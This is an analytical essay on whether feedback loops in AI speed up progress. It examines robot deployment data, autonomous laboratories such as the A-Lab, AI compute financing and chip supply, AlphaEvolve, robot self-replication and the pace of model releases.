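The roboticist Chris Paxton argues in *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* that most deployment data are worth less than people think and that most deployments can't scale. A customer will usually accept a robot only if it succeeds 97% to 99.9% of the time. The easiest way to reach that level is to simplify the task, for example by always presenting the same part in the same position. The robot then rarely encounters anything new, and what it learns is of little use for the next task. Each deployment also needs its own specialists to keep it running.

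As robots improve, they also produce fewer failures to learn from. A robot that fails 10% of the time produces 100 failures in 1,000 attempts. At a success rate of 99.9%, it needs 100,000 attempts to produce as many. At one attempt a minute, a single robot would need about ten weeks of nonstop work, but a fleet of 100 would need only about 17 hours. The problem is much worse for small fleets, provided the robots don't all fail in the same way.

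Paxton's example of slow progress is a nut-inserting robot from the Chinese company Xiaomi, whose success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months. He considers this impressive but thinks it shows how long a robot takes to become useful. The failure rate fell nearly fivefold, from 9.8% to 2%, which would take about 200 times the data if failures scaled with data to the power of −0.3. Xiaomi's engineers probably did more than collect extra recordings, or failures on this task fell much faster with added data than that exponent implies.

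Paxton also points out how many situations a robot could meet. Describing a two-armed mobile robot takes 18 numbers, and each object adds six more. If each number could have only ten values, a scene with ten objects would have $10^{78}$ possible states. No robot could try them all, but the count is a poor guide to how much data a robot needs. Paxton notes that only a small part of this space is useful, and the robots that learned to pour water in new places had seen only a tiny part of it.

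The experiments partly support his argument and partly contradict it. The 5,600 nearly worthless demonstrations are strong evidence that repetition adds little. But Scanford's model learned to read difficult text outside the library, so a narrow deployment can teach a general skill, at least in vision. RECAP shows that a few hundred attempts can make a robot substantially better at the task it already does, which may be all that a company needs if it wants to sell box-folding robots.

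Paxton accepts that deployment data can be valuable where robots keep meeting new situations, above all in homes. Robots there can ask a remote operator for help when they get stuck, though he considers this a very difficult way to collect the right data. A reader of his essay suggests training some robots to look for difficult situations. That could produce more useful failures, but few customers would want such a robot at home. Paxton expects that having enough robots in use will eventually solve the problem, if companies can share the data their robots record.

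#### Self-driving cars

Driving is the strongest case for learning from deployment because every car does the same valuable task in a wide variety of situations. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million miles, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day encounters it once every ten days, while a million privately owned cars that each drive 30 miles a day encounter it 30 times a day.

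Tesla has the second kind of fleet. Its customers' cars have cameras, and the company can collect recordings of unusual situations from them. But Paxton points out that this data alone didn't produce a working driverless taxi. When he wrote, Tesla was running robotaxis in cities such as Austin with people ready to intervene, and was learning from their interventions.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, used its own fleet, which was much smaller than Tesla's. Its cars had laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, and it made detailed maps of the areas it served. It also replayed and altered recorded scenes in simulation, so one rare event could provide many tests. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, even though Tesla had far more cars on the road.

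Waymo, the company with less data from the road, was therefore the first to operate cars without a driver. This is good evidence that the number of miles driven doesn't determine which company gets there first, but it doesn't show that deployment data are worthless. Waymo also had more sensors and chose where its cars would drive, and both companies learned from their fleets.

### Data that need no working robot

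A company can also get training data from simulation or from people. If these sources are cheaper than deployment, the feedback loop matters less, because robots could improve quickly without being deployed first.

Zhu points out that data from teleoperation grow only in proportion to the time and money people put in, while software can multiply a few demonstrations. One system turned five human demonstrations into 1,000 simulated ones by moving the objects and adapting the movements. In another test, robots trained on 50 real demonstrations succeeded 13.6% of the time. Adding 45,000 simulated demonstrations, 900 times the number of real ones, raised this to 24.4%, reducing failures by only an eighth. This may be partly because simulated objects never slip or bend exactly like real ones.

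Recordings of people are a more serious alternative to data from deployed robots. In April 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1* described a model that first learned, without any robot data, from over 500,000 hours of recordings of people wearing cheap sensors during everyday activities. It then learned each task from about an hour of robot data. On three tasks, including folding boxes, it succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for the company's previous model and 19% for a version without the human recordings.

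Generalist reported these figures itself, for tasks it chose, and says that other tasks didn't reach 99%. The new model also had better training methods and learned partly from its own experience, so the human recordings don't account for all of the improvement. But they do account for most of the gap between 19% and 64%. Physical Intelligence has also studied human video and reports that robots benefit more from it as their models get larger.

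Generalist also claims that its models' errors fall predictably as it adds recordings. This error is the difference between the movement the model predicts and the one a person made. The water-pouring study and one by Xu and colleagues both found that this kind of error is an unreliable guide to whether a robot succeeds. Generalist's results on real robots did improve with more data, but they don't establish how much data the next gain will take.

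The human recordings are accumulating quickly, but they don't form a loop in the same way, because the robots don't produce them. Generalist had 270,000 hours in November 2025 and over 500,000 five months later. At a constant 10,000 hours a week, the next doubling would take almost a year. The company says it is collecting faster all the time, but the pace depends on how many people it pays to wear sensors, which sales of better robots can help fund.

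Deployment data may matter mainly for the last few percent of reliability. A robot can learn what folding a box involves from recordings of people, but not how its own gripper slips on a particular kind of cardboard. Such mistakes show up only when that robot attempts the task, and a robot that already works well rarely makes them.

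## Laboratories that choose and run their own experiments

A warehouse robot's recordings are a by-product of its work, so most of them repeat earlier ones. An automated laboratory can avoid much of this repetition by choosing which data to collect. Researchers call such a laboratory self-driving if a model chooses each experiment based on the results so far and robots and instruments carry it out, both without human help.

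### Choosing what to try next

These laboratories usually choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the result of each possible experiment, with more uncertainty for experiments unlike those already done. A formula turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score.

Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction and the best so far is 70%. The model makes these predictions for three untried temperatures:

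| Temperature | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 70% | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 50% | 10 points | 2% | 0.1 points |
| 80 °C | 71% | 2 points | 69% | 1.4 points |
| 120 °C | 66% | 12 points | 37% | 3.1 points |

Expected improvement is the average gain over the best result so far, counting a worse result as no gain. For a predicted yield $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a best result $y^*$, it is

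$$EI = (\mu - y^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y^*}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. The laboratory tries 120 °C, which will probably do worse than 70% but could do much better. If the yield turns out to be 60%, the model lowers its predictions for similar temperatures and becomes more certain about them, so 80 °C may well come next.

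A chemist could manage this example by hand. But with ten things to adjust and five possible values for each, there are almost ten million combinations.

### How many experiments it saves

The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach some result, divided by the number the automated strategy needs:

$$AF = \frac{n_{\text{reference}}}{n_{\text{automated}}}$$

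*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 published factors, which ranged from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. The median differs greatly between reference strategies.

| Reference strategy | Factors | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Points spread evenly over the possible settings | 6 | 35 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 |
| Random choice | 19 | 5 |
| People | 2 | 1.3 |

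The groups cover different problems, so the reference strategy may not explain the whole gap. But a weak reference strategy can easily inflate the acceleration factor. If an automated laboratory needs 20 experiments where a good chemist needs 40, random choice 100 and an evenly spaced grid 600, its acceleration factor is 2 compared with the chemist, 5 compared with random choice and 30 compared with the grid.

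The two comparisons with people are poor evidence. In one, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a reaction, while the algorithm needed 10. The other compares people with random choice, so it doesn't test Bayesian optimisation.

A third study that Adesiji and colleagues describe is more informative, though it didn't yield an acceleration factor. It compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists on a ten-dimensional problem. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the algorithm overtook them by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists ever found them. The factor would therefore be below 1 for a modest target and infinite for the most ambitious one. Another team got a factor of 18 or 56 from the same experiments, depending on whether the target was the grid's best result or the algorithm's.

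Only 7 of the 33 factors come from new physical experiments, and the rest come from simulations or replayed old data. The median of 6 seems a fair summary of how these methods compare with mostly weak alternatives, but it is probably too high for a laboratory that replaces competent researchers. The advantage over random choice peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting, then shrinks because random choice eventually finds good settings too.

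#### Fewer experiments and faster experiments

Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports that AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ran concurrent procedures 3.2 times faster. That saves time even if the number of experiments stays the same, but the acceleration factor doesn't capture the saving because it doesn't measure time.

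Multiplying the two gains would usually overstate the total, because a laboratory that runs twelve experiments at once must choose them all before seeing any results. It therefore learns less from each experiment than if it ran them one at a time.

Robots also can't speed up chemical reactions that are inherently slow. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory where robots spend about 76 minutes preparing each sample, but a heating cycle takes 21 hours on average. Robots ten times as fast would shorten the combined time by only 5%. The laboratory instead heats up to six samples in each of two furnaces, which raises the number of samples per day but doesn't shorten the wait for each result.

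### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known claim for such a laboratory came from Berkeley. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) presented the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders. The original version of the paper claimed that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

The targets were crystals that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable. Models trained on published recipes proposed which powders to mix and how hot to heat them. After robots followed a recipe, an instrument recorded how the product scattered X-rays, and software compared the pattern with the one expected for the target. If the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm used the failed attempts to propose new recipes.

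Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none was new. The calculations had assigned every element its own positions in the crystal. In real crystals, different elements often share positions at random, and X-rays can't always distinguish the two arrangements. Leeman and colleagues thought two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. They also found the automated analysis of X-ray patterns unreliable, but were impressed by the robots and the choice of recipes.

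The A-Lab team conceded much of this in Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction*, which *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) dates to 2026. By "novel" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data. They then re-analysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked this work.

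The critics were therefore right that the A-Lab had not shown it could discover new materials. The claim that it can make predicted compounds still holds, but in a weaker form, because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

The feedback loop also contributed less than the headline suggested. Recipes learned from the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds, so learning from failed attempts accounts for only six.

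Fei and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, have since built a version of the A-Lab for materials that air would damage. It measures both a material's X-ray pattern and how well the material conducts ions, so a sample can be useful even if its structure is uncertain. But the AI agents often explained their results by how the atoms were ordered, and the laboratory still had no instrument that could check this. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab is also getting a furnace that tracks reactions as they happen, which could show why a recipe fails.

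### Language models in charge

In the newest laboratories, a language model chooses the experiments, sometimes with help from Bayesian optimisation. The model can draw on published chemistry and explain its choices. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a study in which skill at answering scientific questions didn't reliably carry over to laboratory work.

Four recent projects show how much of the work people still do. Fei and colleagues used GPT-5 to search for solid battery materials. Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make protein more cheaply outside living cells (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* describes a month-long project with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The fourth project is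 AutoDNA, and Sözcü's *Yapay zekanın yönettiği laboratuvar ilk deneyinde kanser izini buldu* gives the largest reported count of its operations.

| Project | Scale | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery materials | 352 samples in 53 days | Successes rose from 1 in 75 samples to 4 in 75 | Designed 89 samples and sealed samples for X-ray measurement |
| Cheaper protein | 480 plates of mixtures in six months | $422 a gram, 40% below the published record | Loaded and adjusted ingredients, and improved the DNA and cell extract |
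| New reaction | 487 experiments in a month | Worked in 37 of 96 attempts, then in 6 of 7 | Found out why the first 384 experiments failed |
| AutoDNA | 11,382 operations in one test | Stored a sentence in DNA and read it back exactly | Restocked and serviced the equipment |

The fourfold rise in the battery project is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds, because it compares one success with four. Even if the agents had not improved, the later group would have had at least four of the five successes about 18% of the time. Individual cases show better signs of learning. In one, an agent attributed a poor result to an incomplete reaction, raised the temperature in steps from 450 to 550 °C and adjusted the composition slightly, after which the conductivity tripled.

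It is hard to separate GPT-5's contribution to the protein project from the staff's. Costs and yields improved sharply in the fourth of six rounds. Just before that round, the staff had changed the DNA, improved the cell extract, and given GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. They also tested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. Smith and colleagues compared that figure with the cost calculated from the earlier paper, not with a new test of the old mixture alongside theirs.

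The new reaction shows that an automated laboratory can quickly repeat a mistake many times. Nearly all of the first 384 experiments contained two incompatible ingredients. Neither the AI nor the chemists had noticed the problem beforehand, and the chemists worked it out afterwards. One of the AI's experiments succeeded, having happened to leave out the ingredient that caused the problem.

People do much less in AutoDNA, where a single typed request starts the whole process. In its reported tests, the system matched yields that experts had already reached, stored data and identified a known cancer mutation. These tests are good evidence that AI can run a laboratory, but they provide little evidence about whether it can discover anything new.

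### Whether one campaign speeds up the next

The loop speeds up progress only if the results of each campaign shorten the next one. The gains compound if three successive campaigns take 100, 50 and 25 experiments, but not if they take 100, 50 and 50, because in the second case the laboratory improved only once.

An autonomous laboratory can reuse some results from earlier experiments. During its 17-day run, the A-Lab recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances. If a new recipe would pass through the same intermediate products as an old one, the laboratory can predict the remaining steps without testing the recipe. Szymanski and colleagues found that this can eliminate up to 80% of the possible recipes for a target. The reduction should be smaller for a target with unfamiliar ingredients.

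Starting with good information can also save many experiments. In one study in the survey by Adesiji and colleagues, an algorithm that began with results from computer simulations needed a tenth as many experiments as one that began without them. This is encouraging, but the information came from simulations rather than an earlier campaign.

When a laboratory uses a language model, one campaign contributes less directly to the next. Fei and colleagues gave GPT-5 the accumulated results as text, and its agents relied less on the published literature as the data grew. The lessons are therefore in a data set about one family of lithium compounds, while GPT-5 itself is unchanged. Those data might be of little use in a campaign on another kind of material. If the laboratory switched to a better model, it would benefit from progress made elsewhere.

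Nobody can tell from a single campaign whether gains compound. A direct test would run a second campaign twice, once with the data from the first and once without, and compare how many experiments each run needs. Repeating this over several campaigns would show whether the saving keeps growing.

Cheaper experiments could form another feedback loop. SynBioBeta quotes a Ginkgo founder, also an author of the protein study, as saying that cheaper ingredients will allow more data and more progress per dollar, though Ginkgo has an interest in customers running more experiments. A 40% saving on ingredients would pay for 1.67 times as many experiments if ingredients were the entire cost, and 1.25 times as many if they were half. The gains would compound only if the next campaign found another large saving.

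#### The slow steps that remain

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that repeated experimentation is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories can remove it. That is plausible for a mixture that robots can test overnight, but in medicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, as Zitnik's *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) points out.

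In materials science, making the compounds that AI predicts is still a bottleneck. According to *From prediction to realization*, AI had identified millions of stable structures, but researchers had made only several hundred of them. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) adds that automated experiments are particularly hard to scale up if they involve high temperatures or several processing steps.

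A good result at one scale may also disappear at another. In tubes, the mixture that made protein for $422 a gram produced 27% more protein than the previous record, but in the robots' much smaller wells it produced only slightly more. Another mixture, at $430 a gram, did well in both. Robots can do some of the scaling up. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* reports that a laboratory called Rainbow made 3,648 batches of nanocrystals and then scaled up production 30-fold, which is still far from running a factory.

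The steps after discovery can take up most of a drug's development time. Suppose finding a candidate takes two years and testing it in people takes eight. A laboratory that worked six times as fast would find the candidate in four months, so patients would get the drug after eight years and four months instead of ten. Another sixfold speedup would save only about three more months.

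## Money, chips and power

Better AI models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data centres needed to build the next models. This feedback loop clearly works, but each cycle takes years, whereas a faster training program can be useful on the day someone writes it.

### From customers to computing power

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was then less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how others put up most of the money. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, with the lease payments repaying the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, will cover most of any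 loss on $30 billion of the debt. The largest protected part pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part, which is repaid last, pays 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres.

Borrowing lets a company order chips before it has earned the money for them, but it doesn't speed up delivery. The table gives rough delays. The construction time comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The plans for Hyperion, a Meta data centre, come from Epoch AI's records of individual sites, which list computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

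| Step | Rough delay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the money | Months | Lenders put together much of Anthropic's financing in early 2026 |
| Receive the chips | About a year | Anthropic's TPUs are due in about 16 batches |
| Build a gigawatt data centre | Two years | Hyperion had no computing power in December 2024 and should have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028 |
| Get a large grid connection | Often several years | Anthropic's partners chose developers that already had access to power |
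| Build a chip factory | Three to five years | TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024 |

Companies can do some of these steps at the same time, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of the individual delays. The delay limits how soon a better model can change the amount of computing power that arrives each year, but not the amount itself, because companies have many sites under construction at once. By Burtsev's formula, a loop with a six-month cycle that could multiply a small lead by 2.25 in a year could multiply it by only 1.22 if the cycle took two years.

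Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that AI companies often buy computing capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Their profits suffer if they buy too much, and customers leave if they buy too little. In April 2026, Anthropic's paying customers were already running into usage limits and outages.

### Fast growth without a shorter doubling time

The main quantities in this loop are growing very fast. Most of these figures come from Epoch AI. The growth of the total stock is from its study of who uses the world's AI computing, and the power record is from its *AI data centers*. Its *Data Insights* reported in February 2026 that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, or grown about 1.6-fold a year.

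| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| World stock of AI computing power, in 2025 | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Cloud companies' capital spending, since 2023 | 1.6 times | 17 months |
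| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |

Growth in spending and in chip performance per dollar nearly accounts for the growth in chip sales, since 1.6 × 1.49 is about 2.4. The match is rough because the periods differ and cloud companies also spend on things other than chips. For this loop to speed up, companies would have to increase their spending faster than they do now, or chip performance per dollar would have to rise faster.

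So far, growth in the supply of computing power has not sped up. Chip sales, measured by computing power, grew about sixfold in 2023 and have since grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next chips.

Growth in the total stock of computing power should slow as well, even if no chips wear out. For example, if the world had 1 unit of computing power at the start of 2025 and 3 at the end, it added 2 that year. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the world adds 5 units in 2026 and 12.5 in 2027. The stock then grows 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, and its growth keeps slowing toward 2.5-fold a year.

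Training compute has grown faster than the stock of chips because companies have used a larger share of their chips for a single run and trained for longer. They can't increase either indefinitely. Training compute has also grown steadily since 2020, which fits METR's finding that it did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

Counting arithmetic operations may miss some of the improvement in chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and computing power 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends heavily on how quickly a chip can move data to and from its memory and other chips. This matters for AI research because a company that uses AI agents as researchers has to run them as well as train them.

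### Why revenue is a poor measure of ability

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Companies rarely pay for a model just because it does well on a test. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

The combined revenue of AI companies can accelerate without any one company growing faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. In this invented example, one firm's revenue triples every year and the other's grows tenfold.

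| Year | Slower firm | Faster firm | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| 1 | 270 | 100 | 370 | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,810 | 4.9 times |
| 3 | 2,430 | 10,000 | 12,430 | 6.9 times |
| 4 | 7,290 | 100,000 | 107,290 | 8.6 times |

Todd therefore asked whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year once it had caught up with OpenAI, or slow to OpenAI's rate. Anthropic's prospectus, filed before its initial public offering in November 2026, provides some evidence. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives $17.0 billion for the third quarter. These quarterly figures are probably unaudited,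 because US rules don't require an audit of quarterly figures in a prospectus.

Revenue therefore grew 145% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, but that is much closer to OpenAI's usual rate than to tenfold. One quarter is limited evidence, and a shortage of chips may have held sales back. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $25 billion by February 2026, which is also an unaudited figure.

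Revenue can also jump when a model becomes just good enough for a job, or when customers learn to use abilities that models already had. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. This is good evidence that they found the models more useful, but not that the models were nine times as capable, since an agent that works for an hour uses far more computing and costs more than a chatbot that answers one question.

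### AI that improves its own hardware

AI can also strengthen the loop by getting more out of each chip. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement-learning system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that took engineers months. Google has used the system for several generations of TPU, but outside researchers dispute whether it does better than existing design software. Faster layout shortens only one stage of making a chip. If a new chip takes 24 months, including three for layout, instant layout would still leave 21 months.

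AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, works on programs. A Gemini model suggests changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Google DeepMind reported these gains:

| Target | Gain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | Recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources | The capacity that poor scheduling wastes |
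| Code for multiplying matrices | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% | The share of training time this code takes |
| Code for attention, a central step in language models | Up to 32.5% faster | The chip's top speed |
| A circuit in a future TPU | Removed unnecessary bits | The size of that circuit |

The second row describes a feedback loop, because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini and helped to train Gemini faster. But if making part of the training code 23% faster saves 1% of training time, that part takes only about 5% of the time, so speeding it up can't shorten training by more than about 5%.

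These gains are valuable to a company of Google's size but small compared with the growth in computing power. When chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows about 1% every four days, so AlphaEvolve would have to find another 1% gain that often to contribute as much as buying chips does.

The gains could recur if AlphaEvolve kept finding new targets, such as the new code that new chips need. But the gains on any one piece of code should shrink, as they did when METR's agents tried to speed up NanoGPT training. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that AI can improve the systems it runs on, but weak evidence that these improvements lead to larger ones.

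### Robots that build robots

Human labour limits how fast factories can multiply, because factories can't make more workers. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that this limit could disappear if robots did the physical work and AI did the planning. Robots would then build factories that made more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with current physical technology, an economy automated in this way could double in size about once a year, and that tiny machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. The world economy, growing at about 3% a year, takes about 23 years to double.

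Davidson and Hadshar also expect acceleration, with the doubling time shrinking as technology improves.

Construction time limits how much better robots could help. Suppose working factories start building new capacity equal to $a$ times their own every year, and each new factory takes $\tau$ years to finish. The steady growth rate $r$ then satisfies

$$r = a\,e^{-r\tau}$$

and the doubling time is $\ln 2 / r$.

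| Construction time | Doubling time if $a = 1$ | Doubling time if $a = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 25 days |
| 1 year | 15 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 20 months | 7.5 months |
| 4 years | 28 months | 12 months |

Without a delay, factories that are ten times as productive double ten times as fast. With a two-year delay, they double only about 2.6 times as fast. To double every year despite that delay, factories would have to start building 2.8 times their own capacity every year. The estimate by Davidson and Hadshar therefore depends on robots building much faster than people do. That is possible, since robots could work day and night, but concrete still has to set and machines still need testing.

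Materials and energy are harder to speed up. A new mine can take more than a decade to open, and doubling the number of factories takes roughly twice as much metal and electricity unless designs become more efficient. Chip factories also rely on specialised machines from a few suppliers. Until robots could make those machines too, the robot economy could grow only as fast as its supply of imported chips. Recycling and redesign could ease some shortages, but they also take time.

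No such loop exists yet. Today's best robots fold laundry and assemble boxes, and people still correct the robots' mistakes. The argument reasonably describes what could follow full automation, but it doesn't explain any progress so far.

### What could slow this loop

Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks for chip companies in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, rather than the processors themselves. The memory shortage also affected ordinary computers. The blogger Alderson shows the price of one kind of memory rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Supply can still rise quickly in parts of the market. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, because Broadcom shipped 65% more chips and the chips were more powerful.

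A chip shortage can weaken the loop because each dollar of revenue buys less computing. According to Todd, the price of renting computing power used to fall by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 it rose 30% in four months. An H100 chip cost around $2 an hour to rent, and Todd thinks it could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If those workers became as good as office staff who earn $50 an hour, companies would pay far more for the chip. Higher prices would encourage chipmakers to expand, but new factories would take years to increase supply.

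Power is a problem because sites are growing so fast. The largest data centres use about a gigawatt, roughly as much as a million American homes. If the power use of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Epoch AI estimates that all AI computing today uses tens of gigawatts. Companies will therefore probably have to spread their computing over more sites, which is possible but makes it harder to use all of it for one training run.

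Researchers and companies disagree about whether money is already a limit. Epoch AI thinks money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because investors lent Anthropic's partners nearly $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off. The Information, writing about a panel of executives from three companies that rent out computing power, calls capital the main bottleneck and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. The loans to Anthropic's partners suggest a similar figure, with about $35 billion for a little over a gigawatt of chips and $11 billion per gigawatt for buildings.

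Epoch's case is convincing for the next year or two but less so for later years. It rests on one company whose revenue grew extraordinarily fast, and on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, which can't guarantee unlimited amounts. In June 2026, Epoch also calculated that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or use savings.

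Anthropic's accounts show how much the company depends on further growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, so revenue covered nearly all its current spending. But The Tech Portal puts its commitments at $895 billion, almost all for computing. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion is due within 12 months. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* notes that the commitments stretch over decades.

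Anthropic also raised $107 billion in November, including $26 billion from six companies, among them its suppliers Broadcom and Google's parent Alphabet. The money gives Anthropic time, but some suppliers are now helping to fund purchases of their own products. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, these suppliers could lose both orders and money on their investments, and they might stop funding AI companies when those companies needed it most.

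Current forecasts mostly assume none of these limits will slow growth soon. Epoch AI expects the growth in training compute to continue through 2030. Broadcom and two investment firms hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts for AI companies by 2028, which would cost about $1 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt. Meeting the 156 gigawatts of data-centre demand that McKinsey projects for 2030, a figure cited by The Information, would require almost $7 trillion. Even these plans don't imply acceleration. If Meta finishes Hyperion on time, the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre will have doubled about every eight months between August 2024 and January 2028, slightly more slowly than it has so far.

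## How long machines take to build, release and spread

AI companies now replace their best models every few months, while new data centres take years to build. The intervals that matter in judging whether technology is speeding up include the time between releases, the time from a first demonstration to a service people pay for, and the time from the first sale to widespread use. People often cite only the short gap between AI models as proof of acceleration, but these intervals can move in opposite directions. A robot maker could launch new models twice as often while factories still took twenty years to replace their old machines.

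### The gap between releases

The table lists OpenAI's highest-scoring models since GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. It shows each model's gain on the ECI over the model in the row above, or over GPT-5 for the first row.

| Model | Released | Months since the previous one | Gain in ECI points | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
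| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 4.4 | About 4 | 1.0 |

The gap before GPT-5.5 Pro was the shortest of the four and the next was the longest, so someone writing in April could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI's cycle was rapidly getting shorter. The company gained 16 points over the full 13 months, close to the industry's trend. Any single row is weak evidence, because a table that Epoch AI made to compare American and Chinese models gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score two or three points lower, which is about as much as some of these models gained.

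Progress between OpenAI's whole-number GPT versions has sped up, but by less than the release dates alone suggest. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5. The wait was 2.2 times shorter, but the gain also shrank, from about 24 ECI points to 16, so progress per month was about 1.5 times as fast. GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3. Epoch AI compared the two older generations and found dramatic gains in both, but it had to use the tests that mattered in each period because no single objective measure covers them all.

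#### Who is in the lead

Another popular sign of acceleration is how briefly any model stays the best. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Epoch AI has counted 17 changes of lead from then to June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

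More competitors can make new models take the lead more often without speeding up progress. Suppose one company releases a model every year, each 12 points better than the last. Then three equally good rivals start doing the same, with the four launches spaced three months apart. A new model now takes the lead four times a year instead of once, but by only three points each time, so the best available score still rises 12 points a year. A single company could have the same effect by releasing its yearly improvement in four parts.

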